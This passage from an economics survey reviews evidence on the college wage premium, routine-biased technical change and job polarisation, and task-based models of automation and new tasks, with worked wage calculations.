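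The margin of error around that last figure excludes Katz and Murphy's estimate of 0.7 per cent but not the 0.2 per cent implied by an elasticity of 5, so Francis's result is as compatible with a small effect of supply as with none. Annual changes in survey figures are also noisy, which pushes such estimates towards zero, and tests for cointegration often miss a real relationship with only 61 years of data.

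### The flat premium since 2000

Bengali and colleagues extended Card and Lemieux's model to 2023 and included women, whose share of college-educated labour had risen from under 40 per cent in the early 1960s to about half. They found that the trend in favour of graduates slowed from 2.0 log points a year in 1961–96 to 0.5 in 1997–2023, while the elasticity of substitution between education groups rose from about 2.5 to 6.0. With the later values, supply growth of 2 per cent a year lowers the premium by about 0.3 log points a year and the trend raises it by 0.5, so the premium stays almost flat.

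Their preferred version lets both quantities change gradually. In it, demand pushed the premium up until about 2010 and has pushed it down since. They conclude that the premium is flat mainly because skill-biased technical change has slowed. The slowdown began long before ChatGPT, and Bengali told McKay, "I would not interpret this as being attributable specifically to AI."

The slowdown in demand growth is better established than the date when demand began to fall. By the end of the period, the preferred equation implies that a larger supply of graduates raises their premium, the same wrong sign found in earlier tests. Bengali and colleagues give this little weight because estimates from shorter, overlapping periods keep the right sign. They also count easier substitution between graduates and other workers as a change in demand. If the elasticity of substitution were fixed, a flat premium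 and a growing supply would mean that demand was still rising, but more slowly. That may be why Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín place the first sustained fall in demand after 2022. Bowlus and colleagues also find a slowdown after the 2001 recession, but they estimate that skill bias returned to its earlier trend after the recession of 2008–09.

The cause of the slowdown is also unsettled. McKay points out that the people familiar with computers were once mostly graduates, whereas 91 per cent of Americans now own a smartphone. Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo link the slowdown to the ageing of technologies that needed graduates most when they were new.

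### What survives of the model

The best-supported of the original claims is that demand for graduates grew relative to demand for other workers in the late twentieth century, since graduates' relative numbers and relative pay both rose between 1980 and 2000. Correcting for graduates' skills reduces the estimated growth in demand but does not eliminate it. The trend alone cannot show how much of that growth came from technology.

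The best evidence that supply affects the premium comes from comparing age groups within the same year. This comparison removes anything that affects all graduates alike that year, such as a recession or a new technology. Bengali and colleagues compared groups defined by age and sex in this way and found a lower premium where graduates were more plentiful, both in 1961–96 and in 1997–2023. The effect was small, with an elasticity between groups of 11 to 13. Francis's objection to national series that drift together does not apply to these comparisons, but changes in graduates' ability between generations could explain part of the result.

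The assumptions that demand grows steadily and that the elasticity is fixed at about 1.4 have failed these tests. The equation can still divide past changes in the premium between supply and demand, given an assumed elasticity. It cannot forecast the premium without a forecast of demand, and the model does not explain why demand growth speeds up or slows down.

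## Computers and routine occupations, 2003–2025

By 2000, economists had plenty of evidence that firms and industries with more computers employed more graduates. They called this pattern skill bias, but their model with two kinds of labour did not explain why an employer who buys a computer would also want a graduate. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) looked for the reason in what computers do, asking which tasks in a job a machine could take over instead of classifying workers by schooling.

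### Routine and non-routine tasks

A computer carries out stored instructions, much as the Jacquard loom of 1801 wove patterns from punched cards. Computing has become more than a trillion times cheaper, but in 2003 a programmer still had to specify what the machine should do in every situation that might arise. Autor and colleagues called a task routine if someone could write down such rules, whether or not the task was dull or frequent. Driving through city traffic counted as non-routine, even though millions of people did it every day, because nobody could state the rules for doing it.

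| Type of task | Examples | Expected effect of computers |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, with information | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service | Replace workers |
| Routine, manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly | Replace workers |
| Non-routine, with information | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, selling, managing people | Make workers more productive |
| Non-routine, manual | Cleaning, truck driving | Little effect |

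The argument is that as computing gets cheaper, employers use machines for more routine tasks, and workers leave those tasks. Cheaper routine work also makes the people who do the remaining tasks more productive. For example, a lawyer who can search all the precedents in minutes writes a better brief. Demand therefore rises for problem-solving and communication, and for graduates, who tend to be better at both. Office technology in the nineteenth century had the opposite effect on clerks. It created more information to process but could not process it, so firms hired clerks in large numbers.

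In the formal version, output Q is

Q = (LR + C)^(1−β) × LN^β

LR and LN are the labour in routine and non-routine tasks, C is computer capital, and β is the share of income that goes to non-routine work. Because C is simply added to LR, a unit of computing does the same job as a unit of routine labour, and the two must cost the same. If β is 0.5 and the price of computing halves, pay for a unit of routine work also halves, while pay for a unit of non-routine work doubles. Workers who were almost as good at non-routine tasks switch to them. The economy then uses four times as much routine input for each unit of non-routine labour, and all of the increase comes from machines. Perfect substitution is an extreme assumption, but the argument holds as long as computers replace routine work more easily than other work. The example shows how new technology can cut a group's pay outright, which the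 two-group model could hardly explain.

### Measuring the change in tasks

All industries face the same price of computing, so the industries with the most routine work should buy the most computers and change their mix of tasks the most. To test this, Autor and colleagues used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, the forerunner of O*NET, for which government examiners had rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 scales. They chose five of the scales:

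- mathematical reasoning, for non-routine analytic tasks
- directing, controlling and planning activities, for non-routine interactive tasks
- working to set limits, tolerances or standards, for routine cognitive tasks
- finger dexterity, for routine manual tasks
- coordination of eye, hand and foot, for non-routine manual tasks.

They attached these ratings to census and survey data on American workers from 1960 to 1998, and expressed each as a percentile of its 1960 distribution. Between 1970 and 1998 the average worker's job moved up 6.8 percentiles in analytic tasks and 11.5 in interactive tasks. It moved down 8.7 percentiles in routine cognitive tasks and 4.3 in routine manual tasks. Both routine measures had risen in the 1960s. Most of the later decline happened within industries.

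Industries where computer use grew fastest moved away from routine tasks faster than others in each decade after 1970. In the 1960s, before computers were widespread, the same industries showed no significant difference from the rest, so an older trend is less likely to explain the result. Investment in other kinds of capital explained little of the shift. Industries whose share of routine work was 10 percentage points higher in 1960 ranked 19 percentile points higher in computer use in 1997, though the 1960 share accounts for only a tenth of the variation between industries.

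Much of the shift occurred among people with the same schooling, so the hiring of more graduates does not fully explain it. It also occurred within occupations. In 1976 the government's careers handbook described secretaries as typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers. By 2000 it described them as training new staff and doing research on the internet. Autor and colleagues compared the 1977 and 1991 editions of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles and found that occupations with larger increases in computer use had lost more routine cognitive work and gained more analytic and interactive work. Routine manual work showed no such pattern.

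Autor and colleagues estimated that changes in job tasks could explain 60 per cent of the growth in relative demand for graduates between 1970 and 1998. The share is 20 to 25 per cent if the estimate includes only the movement of workers between occupations. Adding changes within occupations raises it to 60 to 90 per cent for the two decades after 1980. They considered the exercise mainly illustrative, because it treats computers as the cause of the change in tasks, although firms choose both together.

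The results also depend on the choice of scales. Finger dexterity is a rough measure of routine manual work, and when the team combined each scale with similar ones, the link between computers and routine cognitive tasks was significant only in the 1990s. Spitz-Oener used the German surveys of workers' activities and also found that computers replaced repetitive tasks and complemented analytical and interactive ones.

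### Growth at the top and the bottom

In *Lousy and Lovely Jobs*, Goos and Manning (2004) pointed out that routine jobs had never been the worst paid. Bookkeeping and skilled factory work require precision and paid middling wages. Filling shelves pays badly, but it relies on hand-eye coordination that almost everyone has and machines lacked. Goos and Manning ranked American occupations by their 1983 pay, divided them into thirds, and counted the workers in each third whose jobs scored above average for each type of task.

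| Above-average score for | Lowest-paid third | Middle third | Highest-paid third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic tasks | 17% | 48% | 88% |
| Routine cognitive tasks | 37% | 63% | 43% |
| Routine manual tasks | 28% | 58% | 35% |
| Non-routine manual tasks | 49% | 33% | 31% |

If computers replace routine work, employment should therefore shrink in the middle of the pay scale and grow at both ends. Goos and Manning called this job polarisation. Skill-biased technical change implies instead that employment growth should rise steadily with pay. A Center for American Progress report objected that nobody had shown middle-skill jobs to be mostly routine. The figures above show that routine work was most common in the middle, but not that it made up most of the work there, so they only partly address this objection.

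To measure polarisation in Britain, Goos and Manning ranked about 370 occupations by median hourly pay in 1979 and followed their employment until 1999. Employment shares grew strongly in the best-paid fifth of jobs, grew less in the worst-paid tenth and fell in the middle. The pattern also held for hours worked, so the spread of part-time work does not explain it.

The number of care assistants rose from about 104,000 to 539,000, and the number of software engineers from 34,000 to 172,000. Teaching assistants and management consultants also multiplied. The steepest falls were among drilling-machine operators, coal miners, foundry labourers and print compositors. These losses do not all fit the theory equally well, since a coal mine can close for reasons unrelated to computers. Some low-paid occupations also shrank; the number of cleaners fell by 24 per cent.

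Clerks are a better test. Many worked in service industries, whose growth alone would have raised clerks' share of employment by 3.3 percentage points in the Labour Force Survey. But industries cut back on clerks so much that their share fell by 2.1 points overall. A survey of employers shows smaller cuts within industries, and clerks' overall share rose slightly in that survey.

*Explaining Job Polarization* (Goos, Manning and Salomons, 2011) extended the work to 16 European countries between 1993 and 2006. It compared the shares of hours worked in the four lowest-paid, nine middling and eight highest-paid groups of occupations. The low-paid group gained relative to the middle in every country, and the high-paid group did so everywhere except Portugal. The shares of managers, professionals, and care and catering workers rose, while those of office clerks, craft workers and machine operators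 fell. In later figures from the same team, which Autor reproduces, the middle group's share fell by between 4.9 percentage points (Portugal) and 14.9 (Ireland) from 1993 to 2010.

Siu and Jaimovich (2019) describe a similar pattern in US figures that Autor and Dorn published in 2013. Between 1980 and 2005, employment shares grew in the very lowest-paid occupations and in those from about the 60th percentile of pay upwards. Autor and Dorn attributed the growth at the bottom to service occupations such as care, cleaning and food preparation. In their model, firms that make goods combine analytical work, routine work and machines, while services need only manual work. Cheaper computers push less educated workers out of routine jobs and into services. Autor and Dorn tested this by comparing local labour markets, and found that in areas that began with more routine work, computer adoption was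 greater and more of these workers moved into services.

### Why low pay did not rise

If demand for low-paid work was growing, its pay should have risen relative to pay in the middle. In Britain it fell. Goos and Manning checked whether more women entering the workforce, or a change in its age mix, had increased the supply of workers for these jobs, but this explained only a small part of the growth at the bottom. They suggested that weaker unions and minimum wages might have held pay down. In Canada, too, employment grew fastest at the top and bottom after 1981, while until 2005 wages grew most at the top and least at the bottom, as Green and Sand (2013) report in *Has the Canadian Labour Market Polarized?*

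In *Assessing the Job Polarization Explanation of Growing Wage Inequality*, Mishel, Schmitt and Shierholz (2013) found the same difficulty in American service occupations. Excluding police and other public-safety jobs, these occupations employed less than 13 per cent of workers in 2007, and their share had grown by only 2.1 percentage points since 1979. Nearly all of their wage growth between 1980 and 2005 came in the late 1990s, when their employment share was flat. Most of their employment growth came in the 2000s, when their wages were falling. More workers at lower pay suggests a growing supply of labour, as one would expect if people displaced from routine jobs were looking for other work, and is poor evidence that employers wanted more service workers.

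The timing of the wider changes is also a strong objection to polarisation as an explanation of wages. Mishel and colleagues traced the decline of middle-paid occupations back to at least 1950, almost three decades before American wage inequality began to rise. The wage gap between the median worker and the worker at the 10th percentile then widened sharply until about 1987 and narrowed afterwards, while middle-paid employment declined smoothly throughout. Mishel and colleagues took no position on whether polarisation had happened. The timing is a weaker objection to the claim about computers and tasks, because routine work was still growing in the 1960s on the measures of Autor and colleagues, so middle-paid and routine occupations cannot have been the same group in those years.

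### Trade and offshoring

A factory job may disappear because a robot now does the work or because the work has moved to another country. Firms can also move office work abroad, and Goos and colleagues cite an estimate that about a quarter of American occupations might become offshorable within two decades. Autor and colleagues' results for computers held after they accounted for each industry's imports and exports. Goos and colleagues tested both explanations in one model and found that both contributed to job polarisation in Europe, but that the routine content of work mattered more than offshoring. Changes in how countries set wages had little effect.

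Their model also allows for the extra sales that lower prices bring, which can create work in other occupations. If a new machine makes hamburger patties cheaper, for example, people buy more hamburgers and bun bakers get more work. Goos and colleagues found that such effects softened polarisation in Europe.

The effects of computers and offshoring are harder to separate than a comparison of their estimated sizes suggests. A manager who can write down the steps of a task for a programmer can often write them down for a supplier abroad, and Acemoglu and Autor note that technology made much offshoring possible. In the European comparison, the routine content of a job predicts its decline better than a measure of offshorability does, but that result doesn't measure how many routine jobs went abroad because computers and cheap communications made the move practical.

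### Occupational averages and individual pay

Studies of polarisation usually give each occupation one position on the pay scale, though pay can vary widely within an occupation, as it does among sales assistants. Goos and Manning tried to account for this by spreading each occupation's growth across the pay levels of its workers in 1976. They still found growth below the 11th percentile and above the 86th.

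Hunt and Nunn (2019), in *Is Employment Polarization Informative about Wage Inequality and Is Employment Really Polarizing?*, grouped individual American workers by hourly pay rather than by occupation, using pay bands with limits fixed in real terms, and followed the bands from 1973. The share of workers in the middle fell and the share at the top rose strongly, but the share at the bottom fell slightly, whereas polarisation would require it to rise. This does not settle what happened to demand for low-paid work, because a care assistant whose real wage rises can leave the bottom band without changing jobs.

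Hunt and Nunn's other finding is harder to answer. They concluded that low-wage occupations' share of American employment had trended upwards only from 2002 to 2012. They attributed the earlier growth others had found to revisions of the official list of occupations, which can make an occupation grow or shrink on paper without anyone changing jobs. Since wage inequality began rising more than twenty years before 2002, they argued that computers could not have caused both that rise and the growth in low-wage employment. But Hunt and Nunn also found that middle-wage occupations' share had declined. Nor do revisions explain the British results, since Goos and Manning reported that essentially all the occupations of the late 1990s fitted into the classification of the 1970s.

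The two sides also disagree about how much of the rise in inequality occupations can explain. Goos and Manning calculated how British pay would have changed between 1976 and 1995 if only the numbers in each occupation had changed. These shifts in employment accounted for 33 per cent of the widening between the median and the 10th percentile, and 54 per cent of that between the 90th percentile and the median. Mishel and colleagues found that a large and growing part of the rise in American inequality occurred within detailed occupations, so changes in the mix of jobs cannot explain that part. The two studies cover different countries and use different methods, but neither supports treating polarisation as the whole explanation.

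### The end of polarisation

In the United States, low-paid service jobs stopped growing as a share of employment around 2010, well before the pandemic. Deming, Ong and Summers (2025), who combined census and survey data in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* to track each occupation's share from 1880 to 2024, think rising labour costs are the likely reason. They found that the shares of both low-paid and middle-paid occupations have fallen in recent years, while those of well-paid managerial, professional and technical occupations have grown rapidly.

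| Occupations | Change in the United States |
|---|---|
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | From 6.5% of jobs in 2010 to nearly 10% in 2024 |
| Retail sales | 850,000 fewer workers in 2023 than in 2013, a fall of about 25% |
| Secretaries, administrative assistants, billing and financial processing | Share of jobs down by more than half since 1990 |
| Managers and business analysts | Rapid growth since 1990 |
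| Low-paid services, such as care and cleaning | Growth in the 1990s and 2000s, none since 2010 |

Software developers and programmers account for much of the growth in technical jobs. Some of the growth in management may be a change of title, as when a firm starts calling its supervisors managers. Online shopping has also created lower-paid work for delivery drivers and people who pack orders. Shops lost jobs even though the economy as a whole added more than 19 million.

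Recent job growth has been concentrated in well-paid work, much as the older skill-bias model predicted, but graduates' relative pay has hardly risen since 2000, so this pattern is not enough to support the model. Routine office work has continued to decline, as Autor and colleagues expected. The speed of these changes is easy to exaggerate. Deming and colleagues found that the mix of occupations changed less between 1990 and 2017 than in any earlier period since 1880. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is AI already shaking up labor market?* (2025), Deming dates a later acceleration to 2019, which makes it difficult to separate the effects of new technology from those of the pandemic.

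Retail may be an early example of an industry changed by a technology that the theory of 2003 did not cover. Deming and colleagues suggest that online sellers outcompeted large shops partly by using machine learning to recommend products, set prices and manage stock. Such software infers its rules from data, so nobody has to write them first. Autor and colleagues had mentioned pattern-recognition software only to say that it had so far played little part in the computer revolution. Their examples of work that computers would assist but not replace included medical diagnosis and legal writing. By 2025, Deming and colleagues listed reading medical images and predicting legal liability from contract wording among the things AI does.

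## The task model of automation and new tasks, 2011–2025

In Autor, Levy and Murnane's model, computers become cheaper but always do the same routine tasks, and no new kinds of work appear. In later task models, machines can take over more tasks as technology advances, and inventions also create new tasks for people.

The idea of moving work from people to machines piece by piece goes back to a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira. In it, an economy makes many products, each with either labour or capital, and grows as inventions shift products from labour to capital. Acemoglu and Autor combined this idea with a theory of trade in which each country specialises in what it makes relatively cheaply. Their model replaces the countries with workers of low, middle and high skill.

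In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) added new tasks to the task model. In 2022 they extended the model to many groups of workers who compete for one another's tasks. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) worked out how new tasks affect each group's pay.

### Who does each task

In the task model, total output depends on many tasks that complement one another. Making and selling a smartphone, for example, involves design, the manufacture of screens and batteries, assembly, stock control and advertising, and extra assembly cannot make up for a missing battery. Within a single task, however, workers and machines can substitute for each other. Either a robot or a craft worker can assemble the phone, and the firm uses whichever is cheaper.

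The labour cost of a task is the hourly wage divided by how much of the task a worker completes in an hour. Suppose a clerk earns $20 an hour and checks 40 invoices in that time, at 50 cents each. An accountant earns $45 an hour and checks 60, at 75 cents each, so the clerk gets the work despite being slower. A tax return takes the accountant one hour and the clerk four. The accountant gets that work because the return costs $45 in wages, compared with $80 for the clerk. The accountant is better at both tasks, but by a much wider margin at tax returns, which economists call a comparative advantage in tax returns.

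A firm won't use software that checks invoices for 60 cents each if a clerk costs less per invoice. If the software's cost falls to 40 cents, below the clerk's, the firm switches to software. It would switch back if the clerk's wage fell below $16. Wages therefore affect whether people or software do each task, and this division of tasks in turn affects wages, so the model has to solve for both together.

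Real firms often switch more slowly. Before mechanical switching could replace its telephone operators, AT&T had to supply new handsets, change telephone numbers, issue new directories and teach customers to dial, according to an article by Feigenbaum and Gross that Autor reproduces in the lecture slides.

### A line of tasks

The slides also set out a simple version of the model with one kind of worker. The tasks are points on a line from N − 1 to N, in order of how well people do them compared with machines. Machines do every task up to a point I, and people do the rest. If the economy spends the same amount on each task, labour's share of income is the part of the line that belongs to people, N − I. The wage W is then

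W = (N − I) × Y/L

where Y is output and L is the number of workers.

Suppose N is 1 and I is 0.40, so that people do 60 per cent of tasks and receive 60 per cent of income. If automation moves I to 0.43, labour's share of income falls by a twentieth, to 57 per cent. This loss of tasks is the displacement effect. Automation also raises output per worker, which is the productivity effect. The wage rises only if output per worker grows by more than about 5 per cent.

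New tasks extend the line at the top. They are more complex versions of old tasks, so they replace an equal length at the bottom, where machines did the work. If N rises from 1 to 1.03, labour's share returns to 60 per cent.

The productivity effect also depends on the supply of machines. If the supply is fixed, automation raises their rental price, and wages do worse. Wages recover some of the loss as firms build more machines.

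### The wage equation

To show which workers gain and which lose, Acemoglu and colleagues divide the workforce into groups, for example by education, age and sex. The wage of each group is

w = (y/ℓ)^(1/λ) × A^(1−1/λ) × Γ^(1/λ)

- w is the group's real wage.
- y is the economy's total output.
- ℓ is the amount of labour that the group supplies.
- A is the group's productivity in all tasks alike, the factor-augmenting term of the two-group model.
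- Γ (gamma) is the group's task share, the share of all tasks that it performs, with more weight on tasks that take it more hours.
- λ (lambda) is the elasticity of substitution, here between tasks instead of groups of workers.

If Γ were fixed, this would be the wage formula of the two-group model, with λ in place of σ. But in the task model, technology can change Γ directly.

Acemoglu and colleagues set λ at 0.5, an estimate that Humlum obtained from Danish manufacturing. With that value and a fixed supply of labour, the percentage change in the wage is approximately

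change in w = 2 × (change in y + change in Γ) − change in A

Suppose machines take over 5 per cent of a group's task share and output rises by 2 per cent. The group's wage changes by 2 × (2 − 5) = −6 per cent. The displaced workers crowd into the tasks the group still does. Employers cannot easily use more of those tasks in place of others, so they take on the extra hours only at much lower pay.

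If inventions also create tasks for the group worth a net 3 per cent of its task share, the change in its wage is 2 × (2 − 5 + 3) = 0. The gross addition must be somewhat larger, because new tasks increase the total number of tasks and so reduce the share of every existing one.

### Four technologies and their effects on pay

In the older kind of model, industrial robots can only be a general improvement in capital, which raises output and everyone's wage. The task model allows robots to reduce the task share of the workers they replace, which could help explain the falling pay of less educated young men in the 1980s.

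The table below applies the formulas of Acemoglu and colleagues to an imaginary economy in which labour receives 60 per cent of income and one group of workers earns a third of all wages. λ is 0.5, and no group can do another's tasks.

| Technology | The group's wage | Other workers' wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation: machines take over 5% of the group's task share and do it 30% more cheaply | −6% | +4% | 60% → 59.2% |
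| New tasks equal to 5% of the group's task share, with a similar cost advantage | +7% | −3% | 60% → 60.5% |
| The group becomes 10% more productive in its current tasks | −3% | +6% | No change |
| Machines become 10% more productive in tasks they already do | +6% | +6% | 60% → 61.9% |

Automation raises other workers' pay because production expands and needs more of the tasks that only they can do. New tasks lower the pay of workers who get none of them, because their work becomes a smaller part of production. Acemoglu and colleagues nevertheless estimate that new tasks raised the pay of every group of American workers between 1980 and 2016.

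A tool that helps people with their current work can lower their pay when λ is below 1, much as better software lowered architects' relative pay in the two-group model. A carpenter with a better drill drills more holes in an hour, but the price of the work falls by more than the amount rises. Most of the benefit goes to other workers, whose tasks are now relatively scarcer.

Acemoglu and colleagues also used American data to simulate a technology that made high-school dropouts more productive in their current tasks, by enough to raise the productivity of the whole economy by 1 per cent. Dropouts' pay fell by 2.1 per cent, while other groups' pay rose by between 1.9 and 2.8 per cent. When dropouts became more productive in every task, including those that other workers were doing, their pay rose by 2.0 per cent because they took over some of those tasks. Automating dropouts' tasks, with the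 same gain in productivity, cut their pay by 22 per cent. Knowing that a technology "augments" workers is therefore not enough to predict how their wages will change.

Improving machines in tasks that are already automated does not displace workers. Better tractors make farm workers more productive, and robots that already weld cars can be improved to weld them better. Output grows, so all wages rise. Labour's share also rises when λ is below 1, because the machines' part of production becomes cheaper. In practice, one invention can both improve existing automation and extend it to new tasks. Cheaper computing, for example, improves the software that firms already use and makes software competitive in tasks that people still do.

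Offshoring has the same effects as automation in this model. The effect on an American assembly worker is the same whether a robot or a factory in Vietnam takes over assembling phones. The effects can differ in a model with several industries, because the country may pay for the offshored work by exporting more of particular goods.

### Automation that saves little

Firms will automate a task even if the machine is only slightly cheaper than a worker. Acemoglu and colleagues call this "so-so" automation because it displaces workers but adds little to productivity. In their formula, the gain in total productivity from automating the tasks of a group of workers is the group's share of income, times the fraction of its task share that machines take over, times the cost saving. In the table's automation example, this is 20 per cent × 5 per cent × 30 per cent, or 0.3 per cent.

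All of this gain goes to workers. Competition makes firms pass the savings on to customers, and the supply of machines can expand without raising their price, so the owners of machines earn no extra profit. Because wages make up 60 per cent of income, a productivity gain of 0.3 per cent raises the average wage by 0.5 per cent. Total output rises by about 1.9 per cent, but most of the increase pays for the additional machines. If the machines saved only 3 per cent instead of 30, the average wage would rise by 0.05 per cent, and the displaced group would lose nearly 7 per cent.

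Under these assumptions, any automation that firms choose to adopt therefore raises average pay. The assumptions are strong, because an employer with little competition might keep the savings, for example, and machines might become more expensive as demand for them grows.

Acemoglu and colleagues give three conditions for automation to lower a group's real wage. The displacement must fall mainly on that group, other workers must not be close substitutes for it, and the cost savings must be small. They conclude that large enough savings raise everyone's pay, but this seems too strong. In the table's example, the group's wage would fall by almost 4 per cent even if the machines did its former tasks for nothing. With λ at 0.5, a group that could not move into other tasks would have to earn more than half of all wages for savings alone to protect its wage. For a smaller group, the ability to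 move into other tasks matters more.

### Ripple effects

When bookkeepers lose tasks to software and their pay falls, employers start giving them some of the work that receptionists used to do. This happens first with tasks that both groups can do at about the same cost. Bookkeepers recover part of their loss, and there is downward pressure on receptionists' pay. Receptionists may then compete for some of the work of shop assistants. Acemoglu and colleagues call these changes ripple effects.

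Suppose, as in the earlier example, that bookkeepers lose 5 per cent of their task share and output rises by 2 per cent. Without competition for tasks, bookkeepers' pay falls by 6 per cent and receptionists' pay rises by 4 per cent. Now suppose that the two groups are the same size and compete for tasks, so that each 1 per cent fall in bookkeepers' pay relative to receptionists' pay raises bookkeepers' task share by 0.5 per cent and lowers receptionists' by the same percentage. Bookkeepers' pay then falls by only 2.7 per cent, and receptionists' pay rises by only 0.7 per cent. If output had risen by 1 per cent instead of 2, receptionists' pay would have fallen by 1.3 per cent, even though machines had taken none of their tasks.

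With hundreds of groups, the calculation needs a table of numbers called the propagation matrix, Θ (theta):

changes in wages = Θ × (change in output + direct changes in task shares)

Each entry in Θ gives the effect of a change in one group's tasks on its own wage or another group's, after all the rounds of competition. In the example, the entry is 4/3 for a group's own tasks and 2/3 for the other group's. Bookkeepers therefore bear two-thirds of the displacement and pass on a third. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that American groups bear about 45 per cent of their displacement on average.

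Ripple effects spread losses more evenly, but also to people whose own work has not changed. When machines take over middle-paid tasks, the people who did those tasks may compete for low-paid jobs and push down wages in those jobs. That would fit the evidence from Britain, where employment in the worst-paid jobs grew while their relative pay fell.

Competition for tasks also helps explain the elasticity of substitution between groups of workers, which the two-group model takes as given. In the task model, this elasticity is λ plus a term for competition over tasks. That term is large when two groups are about equally good at the tasks on the border between them. If technology changes which tasks lie on that border, the elasticity can change too. This may be one reason estimates of the elasticity between graduates and other workers differ so much between periods.

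### Whether new tasks keep up with automation

Automation alone would keep reducing labour's share of income, but Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) note in a research brief on their model that the share stayed broadly stable over two centuries of mechanisation. They explain this by the creation of new tasks. While machines took over textile work in the British Industrial Revolution, new work appeared in engineering, repair, clerical work, management and finance. As farms mechanised, manufacturing and clerical occupations expanded. In the simple model, labour's share is N − I, so it stays constant if new tasks raise N as fast as automation raises I.

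Automation and the creation of new tasks might keep pace with each other because firms choose which inventions to develop. After a burst of automation, wages have grown less than output, so labour is cheaper relative to what it produces. Replacing the remaining workers then saves less money, while inventing new tasks for people becomes more profitable. Research shifts towards new tasks, and labour's share of income recovers.

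Labour's share may not fully recover. If the burst of automation was a chance run of inventions, the share eventually returns to its old level. But if automation has become permanently easier to invent than new tasks, the economy settles at a lower labour share and perhaps lower employment. And if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, Acemoglu and Restrepo find that machines end up doing every task. Even where labour's share recovers, it does so only in the long run, and people who lose their work may retire before then.

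The economist Wassily Leontief feared that machines would replace workers as they had replaced horses. Acemoglu and Restrepo answer that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and more complex tasks. The balance between automation and new tasks depends on this assumption about future technology. The 2025 version also assumes that each group of workers has some tasks that neither machines nor other workers can do, so no group ever becomes completely redundant. Another limitation of the 2018 model is that machines always take over the simplest tasks first. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that machines may instead replace people in tasks of intermediate complexity, and that steady growth is harder to establish in that case.

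Firms may also automate more than is good for the economy. Suppose a worker earns $25 an hour but would produce only $18 worth of output in the next best job. A machine that does the same work for $22 an hour saves the firm $3, but the economy uses $22 worth of resources to free labour worth $18. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that this happens whenever problems in the labour market keep wages above the value of workers' alternatives.

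New tasks do not necessarily go to the people who lost old ones. In an extension of the model with different levels of skill, automation takes work from less skilled people, while new tasks at first benefit the more skilled, so both increase inequality. Over time, employers standardise the new tasks, which allows less skilled workers to do them too. Acemoglu and Restrepo add that demand for labour might not recover after a wave of automation if the education system is slow to teach the necessary skills.

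## How much of the change in wages automation explains

Between 1980 and 2016, hourly pay in the United States rose strongly for graduates and stagnated for other workers. Among men with no more than a high-school education, it fell in some of those years. Acemoglu and colleagues used the task model to estimate how much of this divergence came from machines taking over tasks and how much from new tasks. They divided workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and whether they were born in the United States, then compared each group's pay and hours in 1980 with those around 2016.

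### Measuring lost and new tasks

No survey records which tasks machines have taken from whom. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore estimated each group's loss by multiplying three numbers for every industry and adding up the results:

- the share of the group's wages that came from the industry in 1980
- the group's specialisation in the industry's routine jobs, compared with the industry's workforce as a whole
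- the percentage fall in labour's share of the industry's income that automation caused.

Suppose a group earned 40 per cent of its wages in car factories and the rest in industries without automation. Suppose also that routine jobs made up 1.5 times as large a share of the group's pay in those factories as of all car workers' pay, and that automation cut labour's share in car-making by 20 per cent. The group's task loss is then 0.4 × 1.5 × 20 per cent, or 12 per cent.

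Labour's share can fall for many reasons, so the calculation uses only the part of the fall that three signs of automation predict. These are the spread of robots in the same industry in Europe, spending on specialised machinery and spending on specialised software. Together they account for about half of the differences between industries in how much labour's share fell. The method also assumes that only routine jobs lose tasks, and that within an industry all workers in routine jobs lose tasks at the same rate.

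To measure new tasks, the team counted job titles that first appeared in the official lists of 1977, 1991 and 2000. It credited each group with new tasks according to how much of the group's pay came from occupations with new titles. This method assumes that every new title is equally important and that each describes new work instead of renaming old work.

On these measures, the average worker's group lost 19 per cent of its tasks to automation and gained 22 per cent from new tasks. Workers without a degree lost 20 to 30 per cent, while graduates lost much less and gained more.

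### Comparing the groups

The table shows how a group's pay and hours per person changed relative to those of other groups. The two right-hand columns compare groups with the same education and sex, and adjust for the growth of the industries they worked in.

| | Pay | Hours | Pay, same education and sex | Hours, same education and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of tasks lost to automation | −12% | −8.2% | −13% | −18% |
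| 10% more new tasks | +8.5% | +26% | +12% | +6% |

On their own, the measures of automation and new tasks account for 67 per cent of the variation in pay changes and 53 per cent of the variation in hours. The pay estimates are similar whichever groups are compared, but the 26 per cent rise in hours depends on the comparison. Employment rates kept rising among women with degrees and fell among men without them, and new tasks went mostly to graduates. Among groups with the same education and sex, the link between new tasks and hours is too weak to distinguish from chance, while the link between automation and hours is twice as strong.

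Between 1950 and 1980, real pay rose by about 50 per cent in all groups, including those that later lost the most tasks, which suggests that these groups were not already falling behind. *Skills, Tasks, and Technologies (Part 2)* (Autor, 2026) reproduces this check from the 2022 version of the analysis. The results for automation also held after adjusting for Chinese imports, offshoring, minimum wages and unions.

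### Results from the full model

Comparisons between groups cannot show whether automation lowered anyone's real pay, because they miss any effect that all groups share. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore put their measures into the full wage equation, which also accounts for output growth, shifts between industries and competition for tasks. They estimate that automation lowered real pay by 4.3 per cent for high-school graduates and 8.1 per cent for high-school dropouts over the whole period. It raised real pay by 17.6 per cent for people with a college degree and 22.9 per cent for postgraduates. Less educated workers' losses would have been about twice as large if they had been unable to compete for other groups' tasks.

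| | Share of differences in pay growth explained | Effect on average pay | Share of total demand shifts explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | 55% | +4.4% | 14.5% |
| New tasks | 8.7% | +7.1% | 2.1% |
| Other productivity growth within industries | 7.5% | +15.4% | 1.4% |
| Higher profit margins | 0.7% | −3.9% | 0.1% |
| Unexplained | 28% | | about 82% |

New tasks raised average pay more than automation did, but they explain much less of the divergence in pay because every group gained from them. Educated workers gained the most, so new tasks widened the pay gap slightly.

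The 55 per cent is a share of the differences between groups. It doesn't cover inequality among people of the same age, sex and education, which also grew. It also depends on the assumption that machines did the tasks they took over 30 per cent more cheaply than people. That figure came from studies of industrial robots, and the team used it for new tasks too because nobody had measured their benefit.

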